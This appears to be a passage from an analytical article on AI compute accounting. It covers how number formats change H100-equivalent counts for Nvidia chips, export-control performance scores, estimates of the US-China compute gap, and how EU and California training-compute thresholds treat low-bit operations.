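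Lu counts many algorithmic gains as efficiency, which makes the thesis harder to test. If efficiency includes everything that reduces the energy needed for a given result, progress at constant power requires efficiency gains by definition. The narrower claim that operations per joule must keep doubling is testable, and the record since 2019 does not support it. Developers could keep making progress for some years with more power and better algorithms, although at a higher cost.

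Meeting demand may require every available source of growth. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that token use grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens with a fixed model grows 3.4-fold. The demand figure relies on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes. If both rates are right, smaller or more efficient models will have to roughly triple the number of tokens produced per unit of compute each year, or prices will rise until some users stop buying.

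### How the number format changes the count

A statistic in H100-equivalents depends on the number format used to compare chips. The table gives the speed of three newer Nvidia chips as multiples of the H100's, using dense data-sheet figures:

| Chip | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | In each chip's shortest format | By bits × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
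| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 8.8 |

A million Rubin chips could therefore count as 4, 8.8 or 17.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says the choice of precision rarely matters because speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. Rubin is an exception, so once its sales are counted, 8-bit capacity will grow much faster than 16-bit capacity for the same number of chips. The 8-bit measure also leaves out differences in memory and networking, which is why capacity for agent work has grown even faster.

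The last column scores chips the way US export controls do. As IFP explains, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, uses "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The B200 scores 36,000 at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The B300 scores 36,000 at 8 bits but 54,000 at 4 bits, because Nvidia increased only the 4-bit speed. The table uses each chip's highest score.

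IFP's estimate of the US lead over China shows how much the choice of precision can matter. Assuming no chip exports to China and no smuggling, IFP forecast that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. The lower figure uses the 8-bit performance of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the higher one uses their 4-bit performance. The higher figure is 2.3 times the lower, though both assume the same number of chips in each country. China's own chips can't do 4-bit arithmetic, so counting in FP4 raises only the US total. IFP's earlier estimate, based on the export-control measure, was 31 times.

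How much work developers do at 4 bits determines which end is more accurate. When IFP published the report in December 2025, it knew of no frontier company using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed to train large models, so 21 times was the better estimate for training. Nvidia has since trained a 550-billion-parameter model mostly in NVFP4, which raises the estimate somewhat. But the assumption about exports matters more than the number format. With unlimited H200 sales, IFP's estimate falls to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The US government decided to allow H200 exports shortly after IFP published the report.

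Unlike these figures, Epoch AI's estimates cover the compute each country already has. They put about 10% of AI compute since 2022 in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States, which is a sevenfold lead. That lead is smaller than the one IFP forecasts, partly because the estimates count chips that China imported in earlier years.

### Legal thresholds

Several governments also regulate AI models according to how many operations their training took. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation doesn't specify a number of bits, and neither does SB 53, so an operation on 4-bit numbers counts as much as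 one on 32-bit numbers under both laws.

As chips improve, a fixed threshold gets cheaper to reach. At peak efficiency, and counting only the chips, 10²⁶ operations take this much electricity:

| Chip and format | Gigawatt-hours |
|---|---|
| V100, 16-bit | 67 |
| B200, 8-bit | 6.2 |
| B200, 4-bit | 3.1 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.4 |

Real training runs need several times more, but the ratios would be similar at equal utilization. Each year, more developers will be able to afford a run above the threshold, and shorter number formats speed up this increase.

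Weighting operations by their length in bits, as the export rules do, would probably be a mistake for models. Training a given model on a given amount of text takes about the same number of operations in any format. If 4-bit training produces nearly the same model as 8-bit training, the two models should fall under the same rules. Weighting by bits would halve the count for the 4-bit version and could put it below the threshold. The weighting makes more sense for chips, because it prevents a maker from doubling a chip's score just by splitting its circuits into shorter units.

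Counting all operations equally, whatever their bit length, would be misleading only if shorter formats made each operation much less useful. At 4 bits, the loss is small with current methods. But if developers start training at 1 or 2 bits and need several times as many operations to get an equally good model, an unweighted count would overstate what the model can do. The EU's wording refers only to floating-point operations, so a literal reading would leave out training done in INT8 or INT4, which California's law includes.
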